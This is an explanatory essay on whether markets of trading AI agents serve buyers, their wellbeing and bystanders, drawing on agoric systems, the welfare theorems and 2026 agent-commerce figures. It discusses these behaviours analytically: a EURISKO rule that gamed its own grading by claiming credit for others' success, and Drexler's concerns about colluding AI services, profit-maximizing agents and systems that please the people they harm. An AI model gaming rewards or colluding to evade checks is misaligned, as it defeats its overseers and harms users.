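# Whether markets among AI agents keep serving human interests

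## What does it mean for prices to coordinate AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and can act on its own, for example by buying, selling or negotiating. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Price coordination happens when many agents with different principals trade with one another, and the prices they charge and pay determine which agent does what and with which resources, without anyone planning the whole. Human economies have long relied on it. Computer scientists had proposed it for software by 1988, and since 2025 AI agents have been trading for real money, mostly in very small amounts.

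Suppose a baker gives her AI agent $20 to find out whether a second shop in the next town would be profitable. Her agent hires another company's research agent for $12. The research agent pays $4 for live data on rents and foot traffic, $3 for computing time, and $1 for an automated check of the forecasting program it has written. Its owner keeps the remaining $4. The data seller's agent spends $1 of its $4 on computing time as well. The baker's agent also pays $2 for a more capable AI model to work on the hardest part of the question, then returns the remaining $6 to her. This example is invented, but *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that agents already buy these kinds of services.

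The baker has paid $14, and nobody else put money in. The research company kept $4 of it, the computing provider $4, the data seller $3, the owner of the stronger model $2 and the maker of the checking tool $1. *Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) describes this as the general pattern for such a system, in which each seller passes its costs on and the final user pays all of them. The baker will never hear of most of these sellers, and none of them took orders from her. The data seller supplied the counts because $4 was more than the job cost.

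Some costs aren't included in the $14. People who live beside the data centre may hear its cooling fans all night, and the price of computing time doesn't reflect that. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit of a trade that falls on someone outside the trade and that the price leaves out. If the new bakery livens up a dull street, for example, the other shopkeepers benefit without paying.

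The baker's agent also had to choose a research agent, and it relied on customer ratings. A rating is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what she wants, which is sound advice. A customer can give a pleasing report a high rating the evening it arrives and discover a year later that it was wrong. Some ratings are even less informative. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, a running count of what software agents do on blockchains (shared public ledgers), covers 817,827 ratings of agents, and ten accounts wrote 38 per cent of them.

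### Whose interests, and in what sense

"Human interests" can simply mean what the paying person asks for, but even that can be hard to deliver. In autumn 2026 the card company Visa sent 22 shopping agents on 15 trips each to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that only 57 per cent of the trips ended in a purchase or suggestion that suited the shopper. Many agents misread what the shopper wanted, or did not ask whether the television had to work for games. These are failures of skill that better models may fix, and they have little to do with markets themselves.

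What the paying person asks for may not be good for her. Suppose the baker is set on opening the second shop and asks for a business plan that will persuade the bank. Her agent can buy her an excellent plan and, by doing so, help her go bankrupt. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Agents* programme has the harder goal of systems that reliably represent their users' "best interests".

The agent's maker may also have interests. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Meta hopes to cover the running costs of its free assistant, Muse, with fees on the purchases its agents make. Meta would then earn no fee when an agent advises someone to keep their old television. The user is still the principal, but the company designs the agent and profits from its sales.

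The widest sense covers everyone the trade affects, including the data centre's neighbours and the pedestrians in the data. Human welfare here means how well people's lives go, whether or not anyone pays for the things that make them go well. It includes the baker's own good and that of all these others.

A price responds directly only to what the buyer asks for. It responds to what is good for her to the extent that she knows what that is and spends her money on it. It responds to the good of bystanders only where a law, a tax, a contract or somebody's conscience makes one of the traders take the effect on them into account. A person who says that markets among AI agents "serve people" may mean that they serve buyers' requests, buyers' good or bystanders' good, and much of the disagreement about these markets is over how far prices can be trusted to serve the last two.

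### Prices and orders

The main alternative to price coordination is command, in which somebody with authority decides who does what. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no single mind can take in the whole economy. He granted that a planner with all the facts about wants and means could work out the rest by logic, but the facts are scattered among many people. A shipper knows of a half-empty steamer, and a manager knows of an idle machine. Such knowledge goes out of date quickly and loses useful detail when somebody compiles it into statistics. The person on the spot therefore has to make the decision. That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and a price provides about as much information as they can use. Hayek's example was tin. If a mine closes or a new use for tin appears, the price rises, and thousands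 of users economise without knowing which happened. Hayek did not expect people to adjust perfectly, but he thought they would move in the right direction while knowing very little.

The baker's agent can likewise put off an optional calculation until the evening if computing time becomes more expensive in the afternoon, whatever the cause of the increase.

Hayek was writing about human planners, but his argument suggests that an AI system powerful enough to plan an economy would still use something very like prices, only without trade. Even a single mind with all the data, he wrote, would have to attach a numerical value to every scarce resource and work with those values, because it could not rethink the whole economy at each small change. It is less clear whether an AI planner could get the data. Faster computing doesn't supply facts that nobody has passed on, though agents that record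 everything they do might pass on far more than people can.

However, Hayek's economy of knowledge can also hide how something was produced. Just as the tin user does not need to know why tin is expensive, the baker does not need to know why pedestrian counts are cheap. They may be cheap because the seller has a clever new sensor, or because it takes locations from people's phones without asking them. The research agent sees the same $4 price in both cases, and the baker's agent sees only the $12 price of the finished research.

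Eight years before Hayek's essay, Ronald Coase asked in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) why so much production happens inside firms if prices coordinate it so well. A workman who moves from one department to another does so because a manager tells him to, not because relative prices changed. Coase answered that using a market has costs, since buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. A firm replaces many of these contracts with one, under which the worker agrees to follow directions, within limits, in return for pay. This suits an employer who cannot yet say what he will want done next month. The arrangement has to save money, because a firm that directs its resources badly can always go back to buying on the open market.

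AI agents can lower both of the costs Coase compared, that of trading in a market and that of directing work inside a firm. The fee for processing a credit card payment of a few cents can exceed the price of the service, as Grigera Naón notes, so sellers have had good reason to bundle small services into subscriptions. Payment systems made for software remove much of that cost, and agents can compare offers and negotiate at little expense to their owners. These changes favour trade, but a coordinating agent that can start a hundred copies of a worker agent and brief them in seconds also makes directing work cheaper. Coase's theory gives reason to expect the boundary between firms and markets to move, but it does not by itself settle which way.

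### A company's own team of agents

Many "multi-agent systems" are run by command, in Coase's sense. A company gives a task to a coordinating agent, which splits it up, assigns the parts to other agents and combines the results. These agents do not bid for the parts, and they cannot leave for a better offer. They may have a limit on how much computing they can use, but it is like a department's budget. One owner pays for all the work and receives the result.

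In open trade the agents have different principals. Each agent can turn a job down if the price is too low, and each principal keeps what its own agent earns. Open trade can easily include groups of agents under central direction. The baker's research agent may have forty others working under its orders, but her agent still deals with it as one seller with one price. Miller and Drexler expected this mixture, "islands of central direction in a sea of trade". Some cases fall between the two forms. Coase mentions that a department store may let its sections bid against each other for floor space, and a company could likewise let its own agents bid for processors. Prices would then coordinate the agents, but every bidder would have the same owner, who could overrule the result.

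Whether the agents work for one company or for a chain of independent owners matters a good deal to people outside the trade. When a company's own team does harm, somebody in the company gave the orders and can change them. In a chain, each owner has instructed only their own agent. The baker can forbid her agent to buy data taken from phones without consent, but the research agent can still buy such data with her money unless the contract between the two agents repeats the condition. Each contract further down the chain would have to repeat it too.

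### Trade by AI agents in late 2026

Shopping is the most visible part of this trade, but agents still do very little of it. The National Retail Federation found that 59 per cent of US shoppers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping over the Black Friday weekend, according to *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (Bisaha, 2026). But autonomous agents made less than 1 per cent of transactions on Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (International Business Times, 2026).

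The payment company Stripe's figures are lower still. Landymore reports that Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by AI agents over those days, compared with $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same period in 2025. That is about one dollar in 2,000. Stripe's head of economic research called agent shopping "a three-month-old technology" and said that early users seemed to be coming back.

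AI agents already have the tools to make more purchases. Konrad (2026) reported in *Data* that by October about 200 agents could pay through Link, Stripe's digital wallet. In November OpenAI introduced its own wallet, which lets agents complete purchases within limits the customer sets. But Wahba reports that only 23 per cent of adults would trust AI to handle transactions for them.

Agents that buy what they need during a task make far more payments. A developer puts digital dollars into an agent's wallet, and the agent spends them without asking anyone to approve each purchase. The main system for this is x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025. On Base, a blockchain that grew out of Coinbase, agents had made about 1,500 x402 payments by the middle of 2025. A little over a year later the total had passed 138 million, according to the analytics firm Chainalysis,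 whose report Grigera Naón summarises. More than 87 per cent of the payments, or about 120 million, were for less than ten cents each, so together these small payments came to less than about $12 million.

Chainalysis also found signs of regular use. Around 90 per cent of the active wallets it examined received new money within 30 days, up from roughly 71 per cent a year earlier. ASPERN found weaker signs of regular use, perhaps because it counted every account and not only the active ones. About half of the 39,843 accounts that had ever paid did so only once, while 446 accounts made 87 per cent of payments.

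The baker's case depends on agents hiring other agents, which is the smallest part of all. ASPERN, a little-known tracker, counts 413,569 jobs between agents on Base and about $1.0 million settled between agents to date. These figures give only a rough indication of size.

People's AI assistants mostly don't negotiate with each other yet. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, a paper largely from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) imagine two assistants that want the same holiday rooms for the same dates. One accepts payment from the other to give up the rooms, then spends the money on something its user cares about more. Both users may be better off. But Tomašev and colleagues also cite early studies in which the more capable assistant got the better deal for its user, so the gains may go mainly to people who can afford the best agent. They expect a very large agent economy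 to emerge without anyone designing it. They also expect few barriers between it and the human economy, so a crash among the agents could spread to everyone else. The sums agents trade today are too small to show whom such an economy would serve, and the argument rests mainly on economic theory and experiments.

People who expect these markets to serve human interests argue that every chain of payments leads back to a human customer, whose choices decide which agents prosper. Critics respond that prices make agents respond only to those who pay and only to what can be measured, so agents neglect harms they don't have to pay for and benefits nobody measures. They also argue that people lose influence over agents as the human share of spending falls.

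## Why did early proponents expect markets of software agents to serve people?

The claim that every chain of payments leads back to a human customer comes from three papers that the computer scientist Mark Miller and the engineer Eric Drexler published in 1988. Networks were beginning to connect machines that ran programs by thousands of different authors, and Miller and Drexler wanted a way for those programs to share processors and memory. They noted in *Markets and Computation* that a round-robin scheduler, which gives each running program a turn in order, favours any program that starts more copies of itself, since each copy gets its own turn and everyone else waits longer. A fixed rule also can't take account of which job is urgent, because that knowledge is scattered among the people who write the programs.

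Early proponents proposed an agoric system, named after the Greek word for a marketplace, in which pieces of software trade resources and services with one another. Each piece could be as small as a short routine or as large as a database. No piece can read or alter another's contents, or take another's processor time, memory or money without its consent. A computer can thus make theft impossible, whereas human law can only punish it afterward. The rest of the argument depends on this protection, because a program that could steal resources would not have to earn them by selling anything.

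### From processor time to the user's money

*Incentive Engineering* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) proposes auctioning each slice of a processor's time to programs. A program has to be running to raise its own bid, so one that kept losing would never get the chance. Bids therefore rise automatically. A bid that opens at b and rises by r per second reaches b + rt after t seconds. A program that opens at zero and gains 3 credits a second will pass a rival's fixed bid of 20 within seven seconds. The highest bidder gets the slice but pays only the second-highest bid. In an ordinary auction of this kind, bidders do best to bid what the time is worth to them, and have no reason to guess what others will offer.

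A bid that rises automatically can exceed what the job is worth, so somebody has to set a limit. Miller and Drexler gave this role to a "well-funded object", a program that would typically represent a human user and pay for work done on the user's behalf. The system's guarantee that a job will eventually run lasts only as long as the user is willing to pay for it.

Programs would rent memory. A program that others rely on would charge them a fee for staying available and use the fees to pay its rent. A program that nobody wants would earn nothing, and the owner of the memory would remove it. Rent would also remove some useless files that other methods struggle with. Suppose three useless files sit on three companies' machines, and each contains a link to the next. Every file looks as if something still needs it, and the companies may not trust each other enough to bring the files together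 and check. If storage required rent, the files would run out of money without anyone having to inspect them.

Once everything has a price, a program can follow the simple rule of selling its product for more than its inputs cost. Suppose it buys $3 of processor time and $2 of data, and sells the result for $6. In a working market, the $5 it spent reflects what other buyers would have paid for those inputs, so it measures what the rest of the system gave up. The program has added a dollar of value as "judged by the rest of the system as a whole", even though it looked only at its own accounts. If it can sell the result for only $4, it has wasted resources, and its losses will force it to stop.

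Programs can use the same prices to make technical choices. A program that often needs a result can store it or recompute it each time. Storing it is cheaper when an hour of storage costs less than recomputing the result for every request in that hour. Programs therefore discard their least useful stored results when memory becomes expensive and keep more results when processing becomes expensive.

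Miller and Drexler saw no moral reason to let simple programs make their own decisions. They wanted to do so only because they expected prices to lead the programs to decisions that served the general interest. All the money in such a market ultimately comes from users, so when users stop paying for a service they don't find useful, that service's suppliers lose income too. Miller and Drexler concluded that consumer choice could make such a system serve human purposes, perhaps better than anything programmers could plan or even understand.

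Early proponents had some evidence that unsophisticated programs could find the right price. In laboratory markets, people who traded abstract tokens, without knowing what the tokens were worth to anyone else, quickly arrived at the prices that economic theory considers optimal. Spencer Star had run similar markets among programs with simple decision rules and found comparable efficiency. These experiments didn't test whether prices reflect what is good for people, because the tokens had no use outside the experiments.

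The argument is weakest where it moves from serving "the rest of the system" to serving human purposes. The rest of the system means whoever has money to spend, including other programs. Their judgement reflects human judgement only if the money comes from people, and even then users with more money have more influence. Economists' welfare theorems specify when prices lead to an efficient outcome, but an outcome can be efficient under almost any distribution of money. Miller and Drexler expected the money to come from people mainly because of a lesson they drew from an earlier AI program.

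### EURISKO and a currency that no program can create

Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO searched for new ideas in fields such as war games and chip design. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, some of which invented and graded other rules. A rule's grade, its "interestingness", determined how much processing time it received. Lenat's earlier program, AM, had fixed grading rules. Starting from set theory, AM arrived at whole numbers, prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, although researchers disagreed over how far these counted as discoveries. EURISKO could revise its grading rules, so it could improve how it invented things.

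EURISKO gave high grades to rules that created interesting rules. During one run, a rule reached the highest possible grade by listing itself as a creator of other rules that did well, though it had contributed nothing to them. Lenat reported that long runs regularly ended in various kinds of loops. He limited these problems by adjusting rules by hand and preventing the program from changing some of them.

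In *Comparative Ecology* (1988), Miller and Drexler objected that this fix works only if every rule that assigns grades is frozen, which stops a large part of the system from learning. Forbidding rules to reward themselves wouldn't be enough either, because two rules could reward each other, or a rule could pass resources back to a judge that already favoured it, giving that judge more influence.

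Early proponents thought grades were a poor way to divide processor time among a program's rules, because any rule that could assign a high grade could create a claim on the processor out of nothing. They proposed replacing grades with a currency that no rule could create, and making each rule pay for its processing and for the help it got from other rules.

Suppose two useless rules hold 50 credits each. In every round, each pays the other 10 credits for worthless praise and spends 2 credits on processing. The payments of 10 cancel out, but the pair loses 4 credits a round to processing and is broke after 25 rounds. If a group of programs of any size receives R from outside and pays C to outsiders, its money changes by R − C, whatever its members pay each other. A group that keeps spending more than it receives therefore runs out of money, even if nobody finds the loop of payments or understands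 how it works. Miller and Drexler compared this principle to a conservation law in physics.

A useful rule survives because somebody outside the group buys its services. A rule that is good at inventing other rules can earn royalties on them, so the system can keep improving its own methods without a protected set of judges. Whoever supplies the money sets the problem that the system has to solve. Early proponents expected that in an open system that traded in real dollars, people would be "the ultimate source and drain for the flow of funds". People would pay for results and leave the system to work out how to judge the steps in between.

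By this argument, a group of programs can't support itself through mutual endorsements if each endorsement costs real money. But not every chain of customers has to end with a person, because the paying customer outside the group may be another program. In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler expected programs to buy hardware as an investment and to hire humans to solve problems that needed human knowledge. A program that can save, invest and employ people can also be a customer. Conservation fixes the total amount of money in the system, but programs could still hold some of it.

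They also left the creation of new money out of their analysis because its effects were complex. Unlike their currency, real dollars aren't conserved, since banks create them when they lend. A useless group of programs could therefore survive for some time on credit, or on investors' hopes that it would one day be useful. Miller and Drexler expected competition to eliminate those who paid for useless work. That seems likely where payers can tell the work is useless, but it may take a long time where they can't.

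### Why they expected honest trade

A program could also bring in money from outside by cheating its customers. Miller and Drexler addressed this in *Comparative Ecology* by comparing markets with nature. Animals usually get food by force, so evolution favours teeth in predators and armour in their prey. In a market where nobody can seize anything, a trader has to offer something that the other side prefers to what it already has. Sellers therefore look for buyers rather than avoiding them the way prey avoid predators.

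Early proponents borrowed from biology the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that rivals can't displace once it is common. Their model was Robert Axelrod's tournament, in which programs played a repeated game against each other. In each round, two programs that cooperated got 3 points each, and two that cheated got 1 each. If only one cheated, it got 5 and the other got nothing. The winner, TIT FOR TAT, cooperated first and then copied its opponent's last move. When Axelrod simulated populations in which high scorers multiplied, programs that cheated did well while many others were easy to exploit, then died out as those became rare.

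Miller and Drexler expected software markets to go the same way. Fraudulent sellers would profit at first, but careful buyers would then do better than careless ones, and the market would end up with traders who were "productive and wary". Because checking sellers takes effort, they expected some firms to specialise in it, buying services anonymously, as restaurant critics do, and selling what they learned. A seller with no reputation yet could put up a cash bond. They saw that blacklists fail when a cheat can easily adopt a new name, so they relied on buyers seeking out sellers with good records.

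All of this depends on someone recognising bad service and tracing it to the seller. Miller and Drexler limited their claim for reputation services to cases where customers can judge quality. In Axelrod's game, a cheated player knew by the next move, but the baker may never learn which seller in the chain caused a bad forecast. Miller and Drexler called many of their points hypotheses to test by building such systems and opening them to outside contributors.

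### The problems they left open

Miller and Drexler conceded that fraud, monopolies, economy-wide booms and slumps, and public goods would remain problems. A computer can prevent theft with a simple rule about what each program may access, but no comparable rule exists for these problems because somebody first has to recognise them. To rule out fraud, an authority would have to understand every promise programs could make to each other. To rule out monopoly, it would have to decide what counts as an industry and which practices harm competition. Miller and Drexler thought slumps might be severe or might not happen at all, and suggested building markets without safeguards against slumps or monopolies to see what happened. That is a reasonable experiment inside a laboratory computer, where a bankrupt program doesn't suffer, but it is riskier when people's savings are in the system.

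A public good benefits people whether or not they pay for it, so each has a reason to let others pay. Miller and Drexler called true public goods "intractable in a market framework", although they thought clever design could turn many of them into goods that programs would pay for. They played down the problem in computing and wrote that nobody had yet proposed a strong example. But *Incentive Engineering* contains a fairly good one, and it involves storage, one of the most basic computing resources. When several programs rely on the same stored data, each can leave the others to pay the fee that keeps it in memory. Miller and Drexler had a scheme to deal with this.

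They were more confident that these markets would avoid pollution and other harms to bystanders. "No negative externalities exist in basic resources", they wrote, meaning processors, memory and communications. Every unit of these resources can have an owner, so a program that uses one has to pay for it. This is plausible inside the machine, but the power station that supplies the machine's electricity can still pollute.

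Early proponents considered letting programs vote on rules to deal with the remaining problems, but saw that giving each program one vote would only encourage people to make vast numbers of programs. They preferred to let programs choose among competing sets of laws, with the most attractive ones spreading. However, a set of laws would then succeed by suiting programs and their owners, and people with no program in the system would have no say in the laws.

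### Monopoly and the failure to spread

Agoric systems didn't become the normal way to build software, possibly because markets between small pieces of software tend to create monopolies. Suppose one program holds a useful table of data, and each lookup costs it 1 cent. Ten other programs need one lookup each. The lookup is worth 10 cents to the first, 9 cents to the second, and so on down to 1 cent for the last. It would be efficient to keep one copy of the table and give a lookup to every program that values it at more than a cent. But if the owner has to charge everyone the same price, it profits most by charging 6 cents. It then sells five lookups for a profit of 25 cents, while four programs go without a lookup that is worth more to them than it costs to provide. Some programs may keep their own copies of old answers, which wastes memory.

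A programmer who noticed this could merge the table with the programs that use it, and the internal price would disappear. But the merged program may be the only supplier of something else, which gives a reason to merge it with its customers too. If this continues, the market becomes one large program under central direction.

The best reply is that this process has a natural limit, because a programmer can merge programs only if they have the same owner or their owners agree. Inside one company, monopoly prices add to the costs of trading that Coase described, so it makes sense to direct the work instead of pricing it. Between companies that don't share goals, merging is difficult and prices are more useful. Cloud companies, for example, sell processing and storage to outsiders by the second. Monopoly can still arise between owners. Software is easy to copy, which should help competitors,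 but Miller and Drexler wanted to protect it from copying so that its authors could charge for it. They expected the knowledge behind a service to spread eventually and competition to push its price down towards the cost of computing.

The slow spread of agoric systems also has simpler explanations. Miller and Drexler wrote in 1988 that programmers had no pressing need for markets yet, that accounting and negotiation weren't worth the overhead in small systems, and that academic networks already rewarded useful software with reputation. Programmers' time later became far more expensive than the computing time that a market would save, and payments of a few cents remained impractical until recently. The slow spread is therefore weak evidence against the claim that agoric systems would serve people, since it may only reflect that trading wasn't yet worth the trouble.

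### From prices to services and mutual checks

When Drexler returned to the coordination of AI three decades later, his argument relied much less on prices. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) described advanced AI as a large collection of services, which he called comprehensive AI services. Together, these services could do anything a single generally intelligent agent could do, including develop new services. Each would carry out a bounded task, such as translating a book, with limited time and resources. A translation system might need to know a great deal about the world, but seizing more computers would only hinder the translation.

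Drexler relied on human direction and specialisation to keep such a system useful. People would choose the goals and make the major strategic decisions, where good judgement matters more than speed. AI systems trained to predict what people approve of would help guide the rest. Some systems would propose answers and others would look for faults in them. He argued that collusion among them would be fragile if there were many, with different training and opposing roles, and if any single critic could expose a misleading answer. If they kept no memory from one problem to the next, it would be even harder for them to build trust with each other.

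AI systems still compete, since they usually gain resources by providing services that somebody values, but Drexler adds that they could also gain resources through theft or fraud. Jobs can also be matched to suppliers without relying on prices and reputations, as the 1988 proposals did. He suggests describing both tasks and services as long lists of numbers, with similar things having similar numbers, and sending each task to the service whose numbers are closest.

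The change is clearest in Drexler's attitude to making money. In an agoric system, higher revenue signals that a program is doing something useful. In 2019 Drexler listed "money-maximizers", adaptive agents that pursue profit without limit, as an especially difficult danger. The two positions are compatible, because profit is a reasonable sign of usefulness if theft and fraud are impossible and every harm has a price. Drexler's later warning is about agents acting in the wider world, where none of these conditions can be assumed. An owner who wants more money has an obvious reason to build a money-maximizer.

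Miller took the older idea further in a book with Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann, which Duettmann later revised in *Gaming the Future* (2024). People disagree about what is valuable, and future AI systems may have goals that seem very strange to us, so the book recommends rules under which all of them can deal with each other by consent. People tend to agree only to exchanges they expect to benefit from, so as a rule of thumb, voluntary dealings move civilisation towards changes that help somebody and harm nobody. Prices and property matter because they help strangers find such exchanges.

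Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, an earlier version of the book's chapter on AI, calls civilisation "a superintelligence that is aligned with human interests". Civilisation is superintelligent in the sense that it combines the abilities of many people and institutions. Miller and Drexler had already taken this view of society in 1988. The chapter considers civilisation aligned because it increasingly favours voluntary cooperation, which leaves each participant better off by their own standards. The chapter proposes bringing AI systems into this arrangement rather than handing the world to one powerful AI and hoping that it has the right values.

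This claim is about participants, and extending it to people outside the exchange requires something more. It also depends on much besides prices. The chapter lists six ways to keep an agent working for its principal: choosing it carefully, inspecting it, restricting what it can do, explaining the request, rewarding cooperation and monitoring the results. Only the reward clearly involves payment. Much of the rest of the chapter is about dividing power, as the US Constitution does, so that no party can overpower the others. The chapter even raises concerns about agents that respond to incentives alone, although the programs of 1988 weren't supposed to need a conscience. It points out that shame and a limited ability to lie help to keep people honest, and that AI agents may have neither restraint.

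### What voluntary exchange did for orangutans

Orangutans have gained very little from the voluntary exchange that has made many people richer. They can do things that humans can't, such as travel easily through the treetops, but people don't trade with them for these abilities. People have cleared much of the orangutans' forest, usually while following the rules that people made for each other. If AI agents come to exceed humans in capability by as much as humans exceed orangutans, people could end up in a similar position, even if the agents deal honestly and cooperate well among themselves.

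A good reply is that orangutans own nothing under human law and can't refuse a sale, so their losses show what happens to those without property rights. People already have such rights, and they are writing the rules before the more capable agents arrive. People may also gain from trading with an agent that is better than them at everything, because of what economists call comparative advantage: the agent can still benefit from leaving some work to people and concentrating on what it does best.

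These replies are strongest while people can still enforce their rights. Comparative advantage implies that some trade can benefit both sides, but it doesn't guarantee that people will earn enough to live on, or that dealing with them will be worth the trouble. People's rights also need protection from anyone strong enough to ignore them, and prices can't provide it. That need for protection is why *Gaming the Future* gives so much attention to computer security and the balance of power.

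People can also lose through trades they freely accept, because they make predictable mistakes about what is good for them. Drexler warned in 2019 that AI systems would have enormous scope "to please the people they harm", for example with addictive games. Buying such a game counts as an improvement by the user's own standards at the time. Screening out such trades would require somebody to judge which trades are actually good for people, and relying on consent was appealing because nobody would have to make that judgment.

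## Whose wants does a price system serve when AI does the work?

A market in which nobody cheats and every trade is voluntary can still leave a sick person without medicine, because a want affects prices only when somebody has money to spend on it. Economists have two theorems about how well such a market serves the people in it, and neither depends on who does the work.

The first welfare theorem gives conditions under which the outcome of a competitive market is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. Every buyer and seller must be too small to move prices. Buyers must know what they are buying. Everything that affects anyone's welfare must have a price, so unpriced noise from a data centre is enough to make the theorem inapplicable. Everyone must also always have some use for a little more money.

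To prove this, suppose three people have incomes of $5, $3 and $2, and each buys the best basket of goods they can afford. Someone then proposes an arrangement that would make the first person better off and the other two no worse off. The first person's new basket must cost more than $5, or she would have bought it already. The other two baskets must cost at least $3 and $2, because anyone who could get an equally good basket for less would have bought it and spent the change on something extra. Together, the new baskets cost more than $10. But the economy's whole output is worth $10, since each dollar spent is a dollar of somebody's income, and profit-seeking firms would already have produced more valuable goods if they could. So firms could not have produced the proposed baskets.

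The same proof works if the incomes are $9.98, one cent and one cent. The outcome can be efficient even if one person owns nearly everything, because helping the other two would make the rich person worse off. AI agents may bring real markets closer to the theorem's conditions, for example by comparing a thousand offers before they buy. That would reduce waste, but it wouldn't make the incomes more equal.

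The theorem also requires a list of those whose welfare counts. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) points out that economists have usually taken this list for granted, since people had welfare and tools did not. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) But an AI system might be a tool, a delegate that chooses on a person's behalf, or possibly a being with welfare of its own. Adding some AI systems to a list of only humans can make an efficient outcome inefficient.

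### An economy where people only consume

In *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, McAllester (2026) considers an economy that serves only human wants but in which machines do all the work, including the management. People "vote" on what to produce by buying what they want. McAllester asks whether such an economy would need a central plan or competing agents, and draws the answer from the work of Leonid Kantorovich, the Soviet economist who in 1939 developed linear programming, a method for making the best use of limited resources.

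The model has a list of goods and a list of processes that turn some goods into others. One process might turn two hours of computing into a dose of medicine. The net output of each good is what nature supplies, plus what the processes make, minus what they use, and it can't be negative. Some goods never reach consumers because production uses all of them, as when a car maker installs every engine it builds. The others sell at prices that clear the market. The aim is to maximise the total value, at these prices, of what consumers get.

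Engines have no consumer price in this model, but somebody has to decide whether the next one should go into a car or a lorry. They can decide using a shadow price, which is the value of one more unit of a resource, calculated from what that unit could produce. In McAllester's version of Kantorovich's result, a production plan is optimal exactly when there are shadow prices at which every running process breaks even and no idle process would make a profit. If an idle process could make a profit at those prices, its output would be worth more than anything else its inputs could produce, so starting it would raise the total value produced. If a running process made a loss, its inputs would be worth more elsewhere.

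Profit-seeking agents apply this test when they follow Miller and Drexler's rule of selling a product for more than its inputs cost. McAllester concludes that optimal central planning and a free market of profit-seeking agents are essentially equivalent.

The result describes the best plan but not how to reach it. McAllester expects the economy to improve through many small adjustments, with prices measured again as output changes. Small adjustments can get stuck at a plan that only a large change would improve. They can also miss a good that people would gladly buy, because the model assigns a consumer price of zero to any good that nobody has offered to consumers. McAllester warns that this process may have weaknesses that lead the economy away from what people want, but doesn't describe any.

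Suppose 50 doses of medicine would sell for $10 each, but 40 doses would sell for $15 each. A control system that sought only higher revenue would make only 40 doses, because that would raise its revenue from $500 to $600. McAllester's test rules this out because it compares plans at fixed prices. The people who build the control system would have to make sure it also compares plans at fixed prices.

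McAllester also sets fairness aside. He acknowledges that rich people have more influence over prices than poor people, that the needs of the poor are often more pressing, and that the same purchase matters more to someone who is ill. He suggests that prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income. The theorem holds for any distribution of income.

### One hundred hours of computing

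Suppose 100 hours of computing can go to medicine or entertainment. A dose of medicine takes 2 hours and sells for $10, and a unit of entertainment takes 1 hour and sells for $4. An hour spent on medicine brings in $5, compared with $4 for entertainment, so all the hours go to medicine and the shadow price of an hour is $5. If the sick become poorer and can pay only $6 a dose, an hour spent on medicine brings in $3. All the hours then go to entertainment, and the shadow price falls to $4.

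| | The sick can pay $10 | The sick can pay $6 |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow price of an hour | $5 | $4 |
| Profit on a dose of medicine | $10 − $10 = $0 | $6 − $8 = −$2 |
| Profit on a unit of entertainment | $4 − $5 = −$1 | $4 − $4 = $0 |
| What the agents produce | 50 doses, worth $500 | 100 units of entertainment, worth $400 |

The sick need the medicine just as much in both cases, and it takes the same two hours to make. Every agent obeyed its principal. The computing owners' agents found the highest price, and the patients' agents offered all the money they had. Both outcomes are Pareto efficient. Moving two hours back to medicine would help one patient, but it would take away two units of entertainment worth $8 to their buyers. The patient could pay them only $6 in compensation.

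In practice some patients would be richer than others. If ten could pay $10 each and forty could pay only $6 each, agents would spend 20 hours making medicine for the ten and 80 hours on entertainment. Competition would bring the price of a dose down to $8, the value of the two hours it takes to make. The forty poorer patients would get none, but anyone looking only at sales would see medicine selling well, with enough for everyone willing to pay $8.

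A price system therefore weights wants in proportion to the money behind them. The agent selling the computing time sees the same $6 offer whether it comes from a desperate person who has only $6 or from a millionaire who is mildly curious about the medicine.

Central planning would not help by itself. Kantorovich's result implies that a planner maximising consumption weighted by price would also choose entertainment. The problem is the goal, and it would remain no matter how many agents shared the decisions. A planner could choose a different goal, but a market will produce something different only if someone changes what people can pay or what sellers may do.

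### People who cannot bid

Unlike the forty poorer patients, a patient with no money makes no offer, so an agent that studies offers and sales to find unmet wants will miss this person. A charity can buy the medicine for the patient, but then the treatment depends on what donors want.

Future people can't bid either, though present owners sometimes have a reason to provide for them. A forest owner can leave the trees standing because the timber will be valuable later, and can sell the forest to another investor in the meantime. The wants of future buyers therefore affect today's price, but over long periods the effect is tiny. An investor who can earn 5 per cent a year elsewhere will pay about $7.60 today for something that will sell for $1,000 in a hundred years. This need not be unfair to future people if someone invests the $7.60 for them, since it would grow to $1,000. But the present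 owner can spend it instead, and no agent in the market acts for the future people who would lose.

A market can fail to produce a change that would benefit every generation. Suppose people can grow food only when they are young, and it doesn't keep. If the young always gave some food to the old, each generation would give food once and receive it once, and the first old people would receive it without having given any. The old can't buy this food, because they have nothing to sell and won't live to repay a loan. The young can't sign a contract with the children who would one day feed them. The proof of the first theorem fails here because it compares the cost of the new baskets with everyone's total income, which may be infinite if the generations never end.

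### Redistribution and who would carry it out

Many economists would answer that the patients' problem is poverty, and that the remedy is to give them money and leave prices alone. The second welfare theorem supports this view, since it holds that under certain conditions a competitive market can reach any Pareto efficient outcome if someone first redistributes what people own.

Suppose a government takes $200 from the people who buy entertainment and gives $4 to each of 50 patients. Each patient can now offer $10, which comes to $5 per hour of computing, and the agents switch back to medicine. As in Hayek's tin example, the agents need to know only the price, so the government can help the patients without learning how to run production.

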